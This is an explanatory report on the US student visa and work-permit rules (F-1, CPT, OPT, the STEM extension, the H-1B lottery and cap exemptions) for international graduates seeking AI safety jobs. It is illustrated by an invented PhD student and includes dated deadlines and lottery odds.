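# International students' routes from F-1 and OPT into US AI safety jobs

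## The path from a US degree to a safety research job

AI safety research aims to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities or finding ways to keep them within their developers' instructions. A good deal of it happens in the United States, and foreigners who want to do it there often start at an American university in F-1 status, which covers full-time study. After the degree, many of those who stay take a first job on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which temporarily allows them to work in the field they studied. To stay after OPT ends, they need another status, and usually an employer willing to apply for it.

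US immigration law has no category for AI safety, so someone who studies deception in language models goes through the same steps as someone who studies databases. This section follows an invented student, Nandini, through those steps. She was born in India, has a bachelor's degree in computer science, and wants to do a PhD in the United States and then work there on detecting deception in AI models.

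Her plans depend on her university, employers, the State Department (whose consulates issue visas) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Within DHS, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staffs the airports and land crossings, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) handles work permits and changes of status. A third DHS agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), runs the Student and Exchange Visitor Program (SEVP), which certifies universities to enrol foreign students.

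| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Admission to the PhD | University |
| F-1 visa | State Department, through a consular officer abroad |
| Entry to the country | CBP officer |
| Summer internship | Employer makes the offer, university authorises the work |
| First job, on OPT | University recommends, USCIS approves |
| STEM OPT extension | University recommends, USCIS approves, employer signs a training plan |
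| H-1B, O-1A or green card | Employer usually petitions, USCIS decides |

### Admission, interview and entry

Nandini first needs admission to a department at a university with SEVP certification. A designated school official, the staff member who answers to DHS for the university's foreign students, then enters her in SEVIS, the government database of foreign students' status records. The official sends her a Form I-20, a printed version of her record. According to ICE's *Students* guide, she must then pay a SEVIS fee before applying for a visa. The SEVIS record covers her for as long as she is a student or on OPT, and school officials use it to authorise an internship or recommend a work permit.

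A consular officer interviews her and, according to the State Department's *Student Visa* page, may ask for evidence of her academic preparation, how she will pay, and her intent to leave the United States when the course ends. PhD students in computer science usually have a stipend, so the question about payment is fairly easy. The question about leaving is more awkward for someone who hopes to stay and work, although the same page allows for students whose plans change after arrival, for example because of a job offer. The officer can refuse her or hold the application for further checks, which may continue past the start of term. Since 2025, applicants have also had to contend with a pause in interviews, visa revocations and social media vetting.

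A visa lets Nandini travel to a US airport, where a CBP officer looks at her passport, visa and I-20 and decides whether to admit her. She cannot use her student visa to enter more than 30 days before her programme starts. If the officer admits her, she receives an arrival record, the Form I-94, and has F-1 status from that moment.

### Visa and status

A visa and immigration status are legally separate, and a person can lose one without losing the other. People use "visa" loosely to mean a foreigner's whole right to be in the country.

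A visa, which the State Department grants, is permission to travel to the US border and ask to come in. Status, which DHS grants, is the legal permission to be in the country once admitted. According to the federal regulation that Pomona College quotes to its students, the period of a visa's validity "has no relation" to how long the border authorities may let its holder stay. For most visitors, the I-94 gives a date by which they must leave. Nandini's is marked "D/S", for duration of status, and the State Department's *What the Visa Expiration Date Means* explains that a student with this mark may remain for as long as she continues her studies or qualifying employment.

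If a student's F-1 visa expires during her PhD, her status is unaffected and she can continue her research, according to the international office at Washington University in St. Louis. But if she travels to a conference in Vienna to present a paper, she needs a new visa to return. That means another application and perhaps another interview, with the same chance of refusal or delay as the first time. Foreign PhD students with expired visas sometimes skip conferences for this reason.

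If instead her visa has two years left, but she leaves the PhD and stays in the US without arranging anything else, she is out of status even though the visa has not expired. Overstaying also voids the visa.

Duration of status suits a PhD because nobody knows at the start exactly when it will end. In July 2026, DHS published a rule that would have replaced duration of status with fixed stays of at most four years, which is less time than most doctorates take. A federal judge struck down the rule on 16 November, before it took effect (The Dispute Index, *DHS duration of status rule vacated*, 2026). As of 18 November, it was unclear whether DHS would appeal.

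### Research and the summer internship

For most of the next five or six years, Nandini's progress depends mainly on her university. She takes courses, passes her qualifying exams, finds an adviser and publishes. Her adviser need not be a safety specialist, since much safety research draws on ordinary machine learning. She faces mostly the same risks as any doctoral student, such as failing exams or having her adviser's grant run out. But if she leaves the PhD, she also loses her basis for being in the country, which an American student would not.

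In her third summer, an AI company offers her an internship on its safety team. An internship often gives research students their first experience of models, computing power and colleagues that a university lacks, and it can lead to a job. To accept the internship, she needs Curricular Practical Training (CPT), which is work the university authorises as part of a student's course before graduation.

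Unlike every later work permission, CPT does not require Nandini to apply to USCIS. She must have the offer first. Her school official then checks that the work relates directly to her field and forms part of the curriculum, authorises it in SEVIS, and gives her a new I-20 with the start and end dates. She may not begin work before the start date. Students generally need a full academic year in F-1 status first, according to USC's *Curricular Practical Training (CPT)* page, though graduate programmes that require practical work from the outset can authorise it in the first semester. Twelve months or more of full-time CPT removes the right to OPT, according to ICE's *Practical Training* page, so four full-time internships of three months each would leave Nandini unable to use OPT for her first job.

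The weak point in this arrangement is the requirement that the training be an "integral" part of an established curriculum. For decades, the government accepted training that either earned academic credit or was necessary for the degree, according to higher education groups quoted in Reuters' *US judge blocks Trump policy restricting foreign student work options* (2026). On 24 August 2026, SEVP's *Guidance for Designated School Officials regarding Curricular Practical Training* (2026) required the training to be compulsory for every student in the curriculum, American or foreign, and excluded elective courses. Computer science PhD programs do not usually require internships, so under that guidance Nandini would have to turn the offer down.

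Universities across the country stopped authorising CPT. *Columbia to resume review of international student work authorization applications* (Chien and Cosgrove, 2026) reported that the restrictions kept more than 120 students at Columbia alone from receiving permission in the autumn. On 17 November a federal judge in Boston blocked the guidance while the case continues, on the ground that the government had probably changed its interpretation without explaining why. Two days later, the Harvard Crimson's *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Restriction on Student Work Authorizations* (2026) reported that Berkeley had resumed processing requests, but Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, which awards its PhDs, had not. A university that authorises CPT wrongly risks its certification to enrol foreign students at all, so caution is understandable. Even with a job offer and a favourable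 court ruling, Nandini may still lose an internship because her university declines to authorise it.

Her one fallback would be to use some of her OPT for the summer, since OPT can begin before graduation. She would need approval from USCIS, and the months she used would come off the total left for her first job.

### The employers

Nandini finishes her thesis and looks for an AI safety job, meaning paid work whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of AI systems. Four kinds of employers offer these jobs.

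AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams that study and test the companies' models. Research non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research do similar work from outside, usually with far fewer staff. University groups (the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is an early example) hire postdoctoral researchers and research staff. Government bodies also test AI systems and write standards for them. The main US one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

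Some of these employers are more open to her than others. Some government posts, and some private jobs done under government contract, are only for US citizens, as Amherst College's *FAQs for International Students Seeking Internships & Jobs in the U.S* notes. Elsewhere the obstacle is more often the employer's reluctance. Amherst's careers office says common reasons for turning foreign graduates away include fear of legal trouble, cost, and worry that someone on a temporary permit will soon have to leave. It adds that large organisations, and industries short of domestic applicants, hire them more readily. This advice, which is about American employers in general, suggests that a big AI company would be an easier first employer than a non-profit with a dozen staff and no immigration lawyer. But safety organisations compete for a small pool of people, so they may well put up with more trouble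 than most employers.

A PhD is a common way into research posts at all four because it gives several years of practice in choosing a question, running experiments and writing up the results, and it produces papers that a hiring team can read. It is not a legal requirement. Graduates with a bachelor's or master's degree can also work on OPT, and safety teams employ policy staff as well as software engineers, who build the tools and run the training. People also move from other technical jobs after proving themselves on a research project. For immigration purposes, a PhD adds time in the country and a publication record, and the record becomes useful again when OPT runs out.

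### OPT and what follows it

Nandini doesn't need a sponsor for her first job. Her school official recommends OPT in SEVIS, and she applies to USCIS for a work permit card. She can't start work until the card arrives, so a slow decision can delay her start or lose her the job. OPT lasts up to 12 months. Because computer science is on the government's list of science and technology fields, she can then apply for the STEM OPT extension, which adds 24 months. Unlike the first 12 months, the extension requires her employer to use E-Verify, a federal system for checking employees' right to work, and to agree a formal training plan. A small organisation that has never done either may unintentionally leave her unable to keep working there after the first year.

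The Congressional Research Service's *Optional Practical Training (OPT) for Foreign Students in the United States* (2025) describes OPT as a bridge to other statuses, which is how Nandini would use it. She has three main ways to move from OPT to another status.

The H-1B is the main employer-sponsored work visa for graduate-level jobs. Most employers must go through a lottery for a limited number each year, but universities, their affiliated non-profits and qualifying research organisations are exempt from the cap. The O-1A has no cap and is for people with "extraordinary ability". That phrase discourages many candidates, but Illinois Tech (2026) tells its students that researchers and engineers qualify more often than they expect, by meeting at least three of the listed criteria. A green card gives permanent residence, but there are annual limits on the total number and on the share that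 can go to people born in any one country, as the immigration lawyers Goss Associates (2026) explain in slides for MIT. Many applicants were born in India, so Nandini's wait could be long even with a willing employer and a strong case.

In each case USCIS can refuse, and with the H-1B the student may also lose the lottery. If her OPT ends and nothing has replaced it, she has 60 days to leave the country.

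If USCIS approves a student's change of status while she is in the United States, she doesn't need a new visa to start work under it. But the first time she flies home, she must get a visa in the new category from a consulate abroad before she can return.

### A master's degree instead

If Nandini had chosen a two-year master's, she would have dealt with the same officials in the same order, but in much less time. She would probably have had only one summer for an internship, since CPT normally requires an academic year first. If a pause like the one in autumn 2026 had run into that summer, she would have lost her only chance, whereas a PhD student could wait for the next one. She would have been looking for a permanent job within about a year of arriving. She would also have had to show the consular officer how she would pay her tuition, because master's students more often fund themselves.

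Afterwards she would have had the same OPT and extension as a PhD graduate, and therefore as many attempts at the H-1B lottery. The O-1A would have been harder to get because she would have had few papers.

Because a doctorate takes five or six years, doctoral students are more likely than master's students to have their visas expire, to need to travel abroad, and to see the rules change between accepting a place and applying for OPT. The four-year limit on stays would have mainly affected doctoral students, who would have had to ask DHS for more time in the middle of their research. Most master's students would have finished well within the limit.

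### What anyone can know about this route

The statutes, regulations and agency guidance apply to Nandini just as they do to other F-1 students, so evidence about the rules themselves applies fully to AI safety. Court filings and government records show which rules were in force and when, but they provide less evidence of how many people a rule stopped.

The evidence is thinner on questions other than the law. Job adverts and visa filings can show which employers are willing to sponsor. Career histories show where graduates went, but usually not their immigration status. Government data are large but coarse. Glass's *OPT for the Future* uses 2022 SEVIS employment records covering 319,203 employers, but an employer's name alone does not show whether a graduate at Google worked on safety or advertising. Surveys record what students intend, which may differ from what they later do. Forecasts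 depend on their assumptions. One forecast, *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026), models how restrictions on foreign students would affect the whole American science and engineering workforce, of which safety researchers are a tiny part.

No known public dataset tracks AI safety researchers by visa status, though a funder or employer may have private records. Without such data, nobody can say what share of the field took Nandini's route, or how many people started on it and had to stop.

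## What the OPT and STEM OPT rules require

A federal regulation, 8 CFR 214.2(f), sets the conditions for working on OPT. NAFSA, the professional association for university staff who advise foreign students, reproduces the text in its *8 CFR 214.2(f)*. The conditions are the same for AI safety researchers as for other students, but the text cannot show which safety employers meet them or how school officials react to an unusual safety job.

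Some of the conditions that universities pass on to students come from SEVP guidance, not the regulation. DHS normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before it changes a regulation, but SEVP can issue new guidance at once, as it did for CPT in August 2026. This difference matters most for people doing safety research on grants, because much of what lets them work is in guidance.

OPT's basic terms did not change in 2026. *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) reports that in October the limits were still 12 months of OPT and a further 24 for STEM graduates. The fees in DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) are only a proposal. Some university pages from the summer are out of date. Arizona State University's *Apply Early for Post-OPT* (2026), for example, warned that students who travelled abroad after 15 September might have to apply for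 an extension of stay as well as for OPT, under a fixed-stay rule that a judge has since struck down.

### Applying for the first 12 months

A student who has been enrolled full-time for an academic year can have 12 months of OPT, and another 12 after moving up to a higher level of education. Someone who spent a year on OPT after a master's degree can therefore have another year after a PhD.

Nandini's school official records the recommendation for OPT on a new I-20, and she then sends USCIS the fee and Form I-765, the application for a work permit. She can file from 90 days before her programme ends until 60 days after, but she must also file within 30 days of the official's recommendation. A student who gets her recommendation early and waits for a job offer before filing can miss the 30-day deadline while the main window is still open.

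According to ICE guidance, the regulations let students apply for OPT before they find a job, unless they are applying for STEM OPT.

Nandini requests a start date, which can be up to 60 days after her programme ends. Her permission to work begins on that date or on the day USCIS approves the application, whichever is later. But she has to complete her OPT within 14 months of finishing her studies, so a short delay at USCIS only postpones her 12 months of OPT, while a long one shortens them. She cannot appeal a refusal, so filing early also helps because it may leave her time to correct a mistake and apply again.

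Doctoral students can also start OPT before they finish the thesis, once they have met all other course requirements. If an AI company wants Nandini to start in January and she expects to submit her thesis in May, she may be able to take the job, but she would use up some of her OPT while still writing.

### What counts as work

The job must be "directly related" to the student's major area of study. The student describes the connection, and the school official decides case by case whether it is direct, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of September 2019 guidance. The duties matter more than the employer's line of business. ICE gives the example of a music graduate who might work for a restaurant as a musical entertainer.

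Nandini's work on detecting deception in language models is plainly computer science. A philosophy graduate who designs tests of models' moral reasoning would have to explain more fully how the job relates to her degree, but she could point to her coursework or thesis. If she instead maintained a safety team's servers, her school official would probably not accept the job as related to her degree, since the regulation has no exception for socially valuable work.

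The regulation sets no minimum hours for the first 12 months of OPT after graduation. The 20-hour weekly minimum that universities give their students comes from SEVP guidance, which Temple University's *Acceptable Employment* quotes. The guidance allows a graduate to work on contract, through an agency, or for her own business if she has the proper licences and is actively engaged in the business. She can also work unpaid, as long as this breaks no labour laws.

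She may be unemployed for no more than 90 days in the first 12 months. According to Temple University, the count starts on the date printed on her work permit, whether or not she has found a job, and includes weekends. Time abroad usually counts too, unless she is on a business trip or a holiday her employer has approved. A month at home in India between jobs would use up a third of her 90 days.

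Stanford University tells its students that they do not use up unemployment days while volunteering at least 20 hours a week in their field, and advises them to get a letter from the organisation as proof. A graduate waiting to hear about AI safety jobs could therefore avoid using up days by helping a research group with a paper, if she works those hours and the group is willing to confirm them.

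The regulation also requires graduates on OPT to tell their school about changes of name or address and any interruption in their work. Swarthmore College's *OPT & Unemployment* asks them to report changes to jobs, addresses and phone numbers within 10 days through the SEVP Portal, an online account. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Optional Practical Training (OPT) and unemployment* (2025), a graduate who exceeds the unemployment limit or fails to report her job may have her SEVIS record terminated automatically. Someone working in AI safety could therefore lose her status because she forgot to report her job. A student who fails to maintain status also loses the usual 60 days to prepare for departure.

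### Where the STEM OPT extension came from

Practical training for foreign students is much older than the STEM extension. The Congressional Research Service's account of the programme cites a Federal Register page from 1947. DHS's *Extending Period of Optional Practical Training by 17-Months for F-1 Nonimmigrant Students* (2008) created the extension, which gave STEM graduates 17 more months if their employers used E-Verify.

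DHS issued the 2008 rule as an interim final rule, putting it into force while asking for comments. In August 2015 a federal court in Washington struck the rule down on procedural grounds, but delayed the ruling's effect so that DHS could write a replacement. DHS's *Improving and Expanding Training Opportunities for F-1 Nonimmigrant Students With STEM Degrees* (2016) took effect on 10 May 2016, the day the delay ended.

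The 2016 rule lengthened the extension to 24 months and added formal training plans, pay protections, and DHS workplace visits. It also raised the total limit on unemployment from 120 days to 150. DHS said the extension's core purpose was to let students add practical experience to what they had learned at university, which helps explain why the rule requires employers to act partly as teachers.

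### Conditions of the extension

To get the STEM OPT extension, a graduate needs a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree from an accredited US university, in a field on DHS's STEM list. Her school official checks the degree's code against the list when recommending the extension. Both the code and the job matter, so a philosophy PhD who works all day on technical tests of AI models gets only 12 months of OPT if philosophy is her only US degree.

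A student whose latest degree is not on the STEM list may be able to base her extension on an earlier one. For example, an AI policy researcher with a master's in an unlisted field could use an earlier mathematics degree from an American university if she received it within the past 10 years and her job relates directly to mathematics. A job modeling the growth of computing power might qualify, but it would be much harder to qualify with a job drafting legislation.

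A person can have two STEM extensions in a lifetime, but the second must be based on a higher degree. A computer scientist who works for three years after a master's and then returns for a PhD can work for another three years after finishing it.

The employer must be enrolled in E-Verify, remain in good standing, and have a federal tax number. The graduate must give the employer's E-Verify number on her application, according to USCIS's *Optional Practical Training Extension for STEM Students (STEM OPT)* (2026).

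Nandini and her employer must complete and sign a training plan, Form I-983, before the school official can recommend the STEM OPT extension. They must list the skills she will learn and explain how the job will teach them, how it relates to her degree, and how the employer will supervise and evaluate her. The employer can rely on its existing reviews, but USCIS requires a plan for the individual student. Her plan might say that she will learn to build tests for deception and that a senior researcher will review her designs. She must evaluate her own progress within the first 12 months and again at the end of the training, and someone at the employer must sign each evaluation.

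**Pay and hours.** Her duties, hours and pay must be in line with those of US workers at the employer who have similar jobs, education and experience. If a small organisation has no more than two such workers, it must still attest that her terms match those of comparable workers in the area. She must work at least 20 hours a week, a minimum now set by the regulation itself, and cannot replace a US worker. USCIS also rules out volunteering, so she could not use unpaid research to keep her status in the second year, as she could in the first.

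USCIS requires a **"bona fide employer-employee relationship"**, and the organisation that signs the training plan must be the one that trains the student. DHS can visit to check. It normally gives 48 hours' notice, but can come unannounced after a complaint or other evidence of a violation.

She also has more to report. She must confirm her details with the school every six months and report a change of employer, the loss of a job or a new address within 10 days. If she changes jobs, she must submit a new training plan within 10 days of starting, and the new employer must also use E-Verify. An employer must report her departure within five business days. She is allowed 150 days of unemployment over the whole 36 months, so if she used 80 in the first year, she has 70 left.

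### How the rules apply to four safety jobs

Suppose that Nandini, with her computer science PhD, could choose between four jobs in AI safety.

| Job | First 12 months | Next 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI company | Yes | Yes, if the company uses E-Verify |
| Researcher at a small non-profit | Yes | Yes, if it uses E-Verify and can train and supervise her |
| University postdoc | Yes | Yes, if the university uses E-Verify and employs her |
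| Independent researcher on a grant | Probably | No, unless a qualifying organisation hires her |

The engineering job is the easiest to fit to the rules. A large company is likely to have managers, salary bands and regular performance reviews, so it can fill in most of the training plan from what it already does. Nandini should still ask about E-Verify before she accepts, since even a large company may not have enrolled. She should also check who her legal employer would be. If a staffing agency hired her and placed her with the company's safety team, the agency would have to provide the training itself rather than leave it to the company.

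A small non-profit can employ a student for the first year of OPT without E-Verify or a training plan. The STEM extension requires both, along with someone able to train the student. USCIS does not let a person on OPT train someone on a STEM extension, so in an organisation made up of a founder and three recent foreign graduates on OPT, only the founder could provide the training. A non-profit can also use a contractor it has hired directly, such as a professor who supervises its research one day a week, but it would have to show that this supervision was enough.

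Some small research groups are not legal entities, and a larger charity handles their payroll. If the charity signs the STEM OPT training plan but the group does all the training, DHS may ask whether the charity is really the student's employer. The rules leave this to case-by-case review, so such a group would do well to ask an immigration lawyer months before the student's first year of OPT ends.

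A postdoc fits OPT's training purpose well, since a professor supervises the work and the job builds directly on the PhD. The main complication is that some postdocs hold outside fellowships that pay a stipend without making them university employees. A postdoc could use such a fellowship for the first 12 months of OPT, but the STEM extension requires an employer who can sign the form and show that the pay is comparable.

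Independent research on a grant is harder to classify. Nandini would choose her own project and work from home, and a funder would pay her living costs. In the first year of OPT, she can make a reasonable case that this counts as employment, because SEVP's guidance allows self-employment, contract work and unpaid work, and her project partly resembles each of them. But it is not clear that grant-funded research is a business, or that a funder who only sends money and reads a final report is a client. Her school official might not accept the arrangement, so she would be wise to ask before she starts, and to keep the grant agreement and a record of her hours. SEVP could also change the guidance she is relying on.

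The extension rules out almost all of this. She would not qualify as a volunteer, and if she worked for herself, nobody could train her or sign as her employer. Cleveland State University's *Employment Requirements during the 24-month STEM OPT* quotes the government's view that students must be "bona fide employees" of whoever signs the training plan. USCIS says only that sole proprietorships "may not be able to" show the necessary relationship, but it is hard to see how a researcher working alone could.

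Setting up a company would not solve the problem by itself. Western New England University (2026) refuses to support an extension for a student who is effectively self-employed, giving as examples a company with a single owner and a student who supervises herself. This is one university's policy, but it follows closely from the federal conditions. SIUE's *OPT STEM Employment Rule* allows for start-ups that meet every requirement. Nandini might qualify if she founded a research organisation with a colleague who could hire, pay and supervise her, and it enrolled in E-Verify, but she would then be an employee of a small non-profit rather than an independent researcher.

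A grant therefore suits the first year of OPT better than the two years of the STEM extension. A graduate could spend eight or nine months on her own project, publish it, and use it to get a salaried job before the extension application is due. If she instead spent the first year in a salaried job and then worked independently, she could not stay on OPT beyond 12 months.

### Dates for a May 2027 graduate

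Suppose Nandini's programme ends on Friday 14 May 2027 and an AI company wants her to start on 1 July. Arizona State University tells its students that applications often average 90 days or more, so it is prudent to plan for four months. (Applicants from countries subject to a USCIS hold may wait much longer.) The dates in the last column of the table allow four months for the first application, two weeks for the university to issue each recommendation, and a spare month at the end of the first year.

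| Step | What the rules allow | Last safe date |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the university for an OPT recommendation | USCIS must receive the application within 30 days of the recommendation | 15 February 2027 |
| USCIS receives the OPT application | 13 February to 13 July 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Give the university the signed Form I-983 | Before the university recommends the extension | 18 May 2028 |
| USCIS receives the STEM OPT application | 1 April to 29 June 2028, within 60 days of the recommendation | 1 June 2028 |

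If USCIS receives Nandini's first application on 1 March 2027 and takes four months to process it, she gets her permit just in time for 1 July. Her first 12 months then run until 30 June 2028. Even if she files on the first possible day, a four-month wait would last until 13 June, so she could not work in the month after her programme ends.

Applying later can shorten the time she is allowed to work. If USCIS receives her application on 13 March, approval comes on 13 July, which leaves just enough time for 12 months of work before the 14-month limit in July 2028. If she waits until her programme ends on 14 May, approval comes in mid-September and she has only about ten months left. If she files on 13 July, the last day the rules allow, she cannot work until 13 November and has about eight months. The company would also have to hold her job for more than four months. Because the STEM extension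 begins as soon as the first period ends, she would have about 32 months of work in total instead of 36.

Time spent waiting for the permit does not count toward the unemployment limit, because the count starts on the permit's start date. If the company withdrew its offer and she had no other work on 1 July, she would reach 90 days on 28 September and would have to be in qualifying work by the 29th.

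For the extension, the student and employer first complete the training plan, then the university issues the new I-20, and only then does the student apply to USCIS, according to University of Southern California's *STEM OPT Extension*. A manager who takes three weeks to sign the plan can therefore delay both the I-20 and the application. If Nandini's employer has not yet joined E-Verify, it needs to do so before these steps, ideally over the winter.

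If she files on time, a slow decision does much less harm than it did in the first year. If her permit expires while USCIS is still considering the application, she can automatically keep working for up to 180 days, in her case until 27 December 2028. DHS ended automatic extensions for certain other groups of workers in October 2025, but Northeastern University confirms that STEM OPT applicants still get them if USCIS receives the application before the old permit expires. With a four-month wait, even an application that arrived on 29 June 2028 would get a decision by the end of October, and she could work throughout.

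The automatic extension stops as soon as USCIS decides. An approval replaces it with the full extension, which runs from 1 July 2028 to 30 June 2030 whenever the decision comes. A refusal in October would end her permission to work immediately. If USCIS still hadn't decided when the 180 days ran out on 27 December, she would have to stop work and wait.

Missing the filing deadline is much worse than a slow decision. She can apply for the extension only while her first period of OPT is still valid, so an application that reaches USCIS in July 2028 is too late. She would have to stop work when her permit expired and leave the country by 29 August unless she had arranged another status or a new course of study. The table therefore gives 1 June as the safe date, which leaves her time to send the form again if USCIS rejects it because of a wrong fee or a missing page.

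If she had spent the year on a grant instead, an organisation in E-Verify would have to hire her and sign a training plan by about 18 May 2028. She would therefore have to look for a job while her own project was only half finished.

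## Staying after OPT: H-1B, O-1A and green cards

With the STEM extension, Nandini's OPT ends on 30 June 2030. The usual first choice after that is the H-1B, because it requires a suitable job and degree but no proof that she is exceptional.

### From registration to start date

An H-1B job must be a "specialty occupation", which DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) describes as work that applies highly specialised knowledge and requires at least a bachelor's degree in the specific specialty. Research on deception in language models fits easily, but an AI policy job open to graduates in any subject may not.

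Congress allows 65,000 people a year to get a first H-1B under the cap, plus 20,000 more who have a master's or doctorate from an American university. USCIS first fills the 65,000 places from everyone, then draws the 20,000 from the remaining people with those degrees. Nandini's PhD therefore gives her two chances in the same year.

She cannot enter the draw herself, so her employer registers her online in March. For jobs starting in October 2026, the registration period ran from 4 to 19 March, according to EB-5 Insights' *USCIS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule Effective Feb. 27, 2026* (2026). If employers register more people than USCIS needs to fill the cap, USCIS selects among them at random and notifies the employers by the end of March.

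An employer whose candidate wins a place has at least 90 days, normally from 1 April, to file a petition. Before filing, it must get the Department of Labor to certify a form in which it promises to pay at least the going local wage for the job. USCIS can still refuse the petition, for example if it doubts that the job needs a specialised degree. The earliest start date is 1 October, when the government's fiscal year begins.

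### The cap-gap

Many students' OPT ends in the spring or summer, months before an H-1B can start. The "cap-gap" rule lets a student stay and keep working until the H-1B begins if her employer files the petition while she is still on OPT and asks USCIS to change her status inside the country. If USCIS is slow, the extension can last until 1 April of the following year. Before January 2025 it ended on 1 October, so people whose petitions were still pending had to stop work.

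Nandini would need the rule most in her last year. If she were selected in March 2030 and her employer filed the petition by 30 June, she could work through the summer and move to the H-1B on 1 October. USCIS sometimes selects more people later in the year, when too few employers have filed. If her employer filed in July or August, during the 60 days she has to leave the country, she could stay but not work.

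The extension ends early if USCIS refuses the petition or the employer withdraws it, so a graduate who wins a place during the first 12 months of OPT would do well to apply for the STEM extension anyway. She should also stay in the country until USCIS decides. Leaving abandons the request to change status, and she would then have to collect an H-1B visa from a consulate before she could start work on H-1B status.

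The cap-gap does not cover petitions from cap-exempt employers. These employers can file at any time of year, so they need to file early enough to get a decision before OPT ends.

### The weighted draw

Until 2025, USCIS entered each person in the H-1B lottery once, no matter how many employers registered them (Employer Law Report, *New Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*, 2026). DHS replaced this system with one that favours higher pay, starting with the March 2026 lottery.

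The Department of Labor sets four wage levels for each occupation in each area. Under the new system, an offer at Level I gives a person one entry in the H-1B lottery, Level II gives two, Level III three and Level IV four, according to JD Supra's *USCIS Implements Wage-Level H-1B Lottery*. The employer must state the occupation, the place of work and the highest wage level the salary reaches. If several employers register the same person at different levels, USCIS uses the lowest. Nandini could therefore reduce her chances by letting a low-paying start-up register her alongside an AI company.

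Because the level depends on salary, a new graduate can get four entries if she is paid enough. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so Nandini might reach Level III or IV in her first job. A small organisation in San Francisco would find it harder to pay her enough for those levels, since the salary each level requires depends on local pay.

The salary needed for each level may soon rise. In March 2026 the Department of Labor proposed raising the entry-level (Level I) wage from about the 17th percentile of comparable local pay to the 34th, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). Level II now starts at about the 34th percentile, so an offer that barely qualifies for two lottery entries today would get only one under the proposal.

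The National Law Review reported that USCIS selected enough people in March 2026 to fill the H-1B cap. National Immigration Forum's *Recent H1B Actions* (2026) describes a significant fall in registrations that year, though demand still reached the cap. In March 2025, the last draw with equal odds, USCIS selected about 120,000 of 344,000 eligible registrations, or 35%. USCIS selects more than the cap of 85,000 because some employers never file and some petitions fail.

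### The odds over three years

Nandini's OPT covers the draws of March 2028, 2029 and 2030. If her chance of winning is one in three each year, her chance of losing all three is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so her chance of winning at least one is about 70%.

Under the weighted system, the law firm Akin Gump estimates that the yearly chance of selection is roughly 61% at Level IV, 46% at Level III and 31% at Level II, according to Particle.news' *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027*. These chances are almost exactly proportional to the number of entries at each level, which implies about 15% at Level I. The last column repeats the calculation above using each level's yearly chance.

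| Draw | Entries | Chance in one year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery | 1 | 33% | 70% |
| Weighted, Level I | 1 | 15% | 39% |
| Weighted, Level II | 2 | 31% | 67% |
| Weighted, Level III | 3 | 46% | 84% |
| Weighted, Level IV | 4 | 61% | 94% |

For example, the calculation is 1 − 0.85³ at Level I and 1 − 0.39³ at Level IV. The new system considerably improves the chances of a well-paid researcher at an AI company and roughly halves those of someone on entry-level pay.

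These figures apply if an employer registers her every year at the same wage level, competition stays the same, and one year's result does not affect the next. They cover only selection; her chance of getting an H-1B is lower, because the petition could still be refused. A raise to a higher wage level would improve the odds. Someone at Level II in the first year and Level III in the next two would have about an 80% chance of being selected at least once.

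The yearly estimates are probably a little too high for Level IV and too low for Level I. A person can win only once, so four entries give less than four times the chance of one. The fall in registrations in 2026 probably improved everyone's odds, and Nandini's American PhD would improve hers further. The estimates cover all occupations, and nobody has published separate odds for AI safety researchers.

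The number of H-1B lottery attempts matters as much as the wage level. If an AI company made Nandini an offer by March 2027, it could register her before she graduated, as long as she had finished her degree when it filed the petition. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance, this fourth attempt would raise her total chance of selection from 70% to 80%. A philosophy PhD who cannot get the STEM extension may have only one attempt after graduation, with about a 15% chance at Level I.

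### Non-profits and the cap exemption

Employers exempt from the H-1B cap skip the lottery and can choose the start date. DHS lists universities and their affiliates as exempt, along with government and non-profit research organisations.

To count as a non-profit research organisation, a charity must have tax-exempt status from the Internal Revenue Service under one of three sections of the tax code, and research must be one of its "fundamental" activities. Until January 2025 the regulation required the organisation to be "primarily engaged" in research, which was harder to meet for organisations that also ran courses or advised governments.

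Charity status therefore satisfies only the first test. An organisation that tests AI models and publishes its methods has a good case for meeting the second. A charity that awards grants, runs a fellowship or campaigns for AI legislation may not do research as a fundamental activity. The definition of research includes the social sciences and humanities, so a policy institute can qualify, but it would need to show reports, research staff and a research budget.

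A non-profit that fails the research test might still qualify through a formal affiliation with a university. Nandini could also work for an ordinary employer but spend at least half her time on duties that further an exempt institution's research. An AI company could try this by placing her in a university laboratory three days a week, though few jobs are arranged that way.

Informal evidence suggests that some safety organisations have used the exemption. In a 2022 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk post, participants said that Redwood Research had used it, as had OpenAI when it was a charity. Such recollections are weaker evidence than a petition or an approval notice. OpenAI's researchers now work for a for-profit company, which has to use the ordinary draw.

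The cap exemption is tied to the job, so Nandini would lose it if she left. If an AI company offered her a job after two years at an exempt non-profit, it would have to register her for the lottery in March, unless USCIS had already counted her under the cap in an earlier job. Even if she were selected, she could not start before October. Her time at the non-profit would also count towards the H-1B's usual six-year limit.

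While she keeps her exempt job, a company can petition to employ her as well without going through the draw. If she leaves the exempt job, she loses the right to work for the company too. Someone who expects to move to a company may therefore prefer to ask it to register her for the draw while she still has time on OPT. Once USCIS has counted her under the cap, she can generally change employers during her six years on H-1B without another draw.

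The exemption may narrow. DHS's 2025 regulatory agenda included a plan to revise who qualifies for it, and a further proposal to overhaul the H-1B went to the White House for review in August 2026, according to IANS's *US prepares wider overhaul of H-1B visas* (2026).

### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), a proclamation restricting the entry of new H-1B workers unless their employers paid $100,000. It took effect two days later and was to last 12 months.

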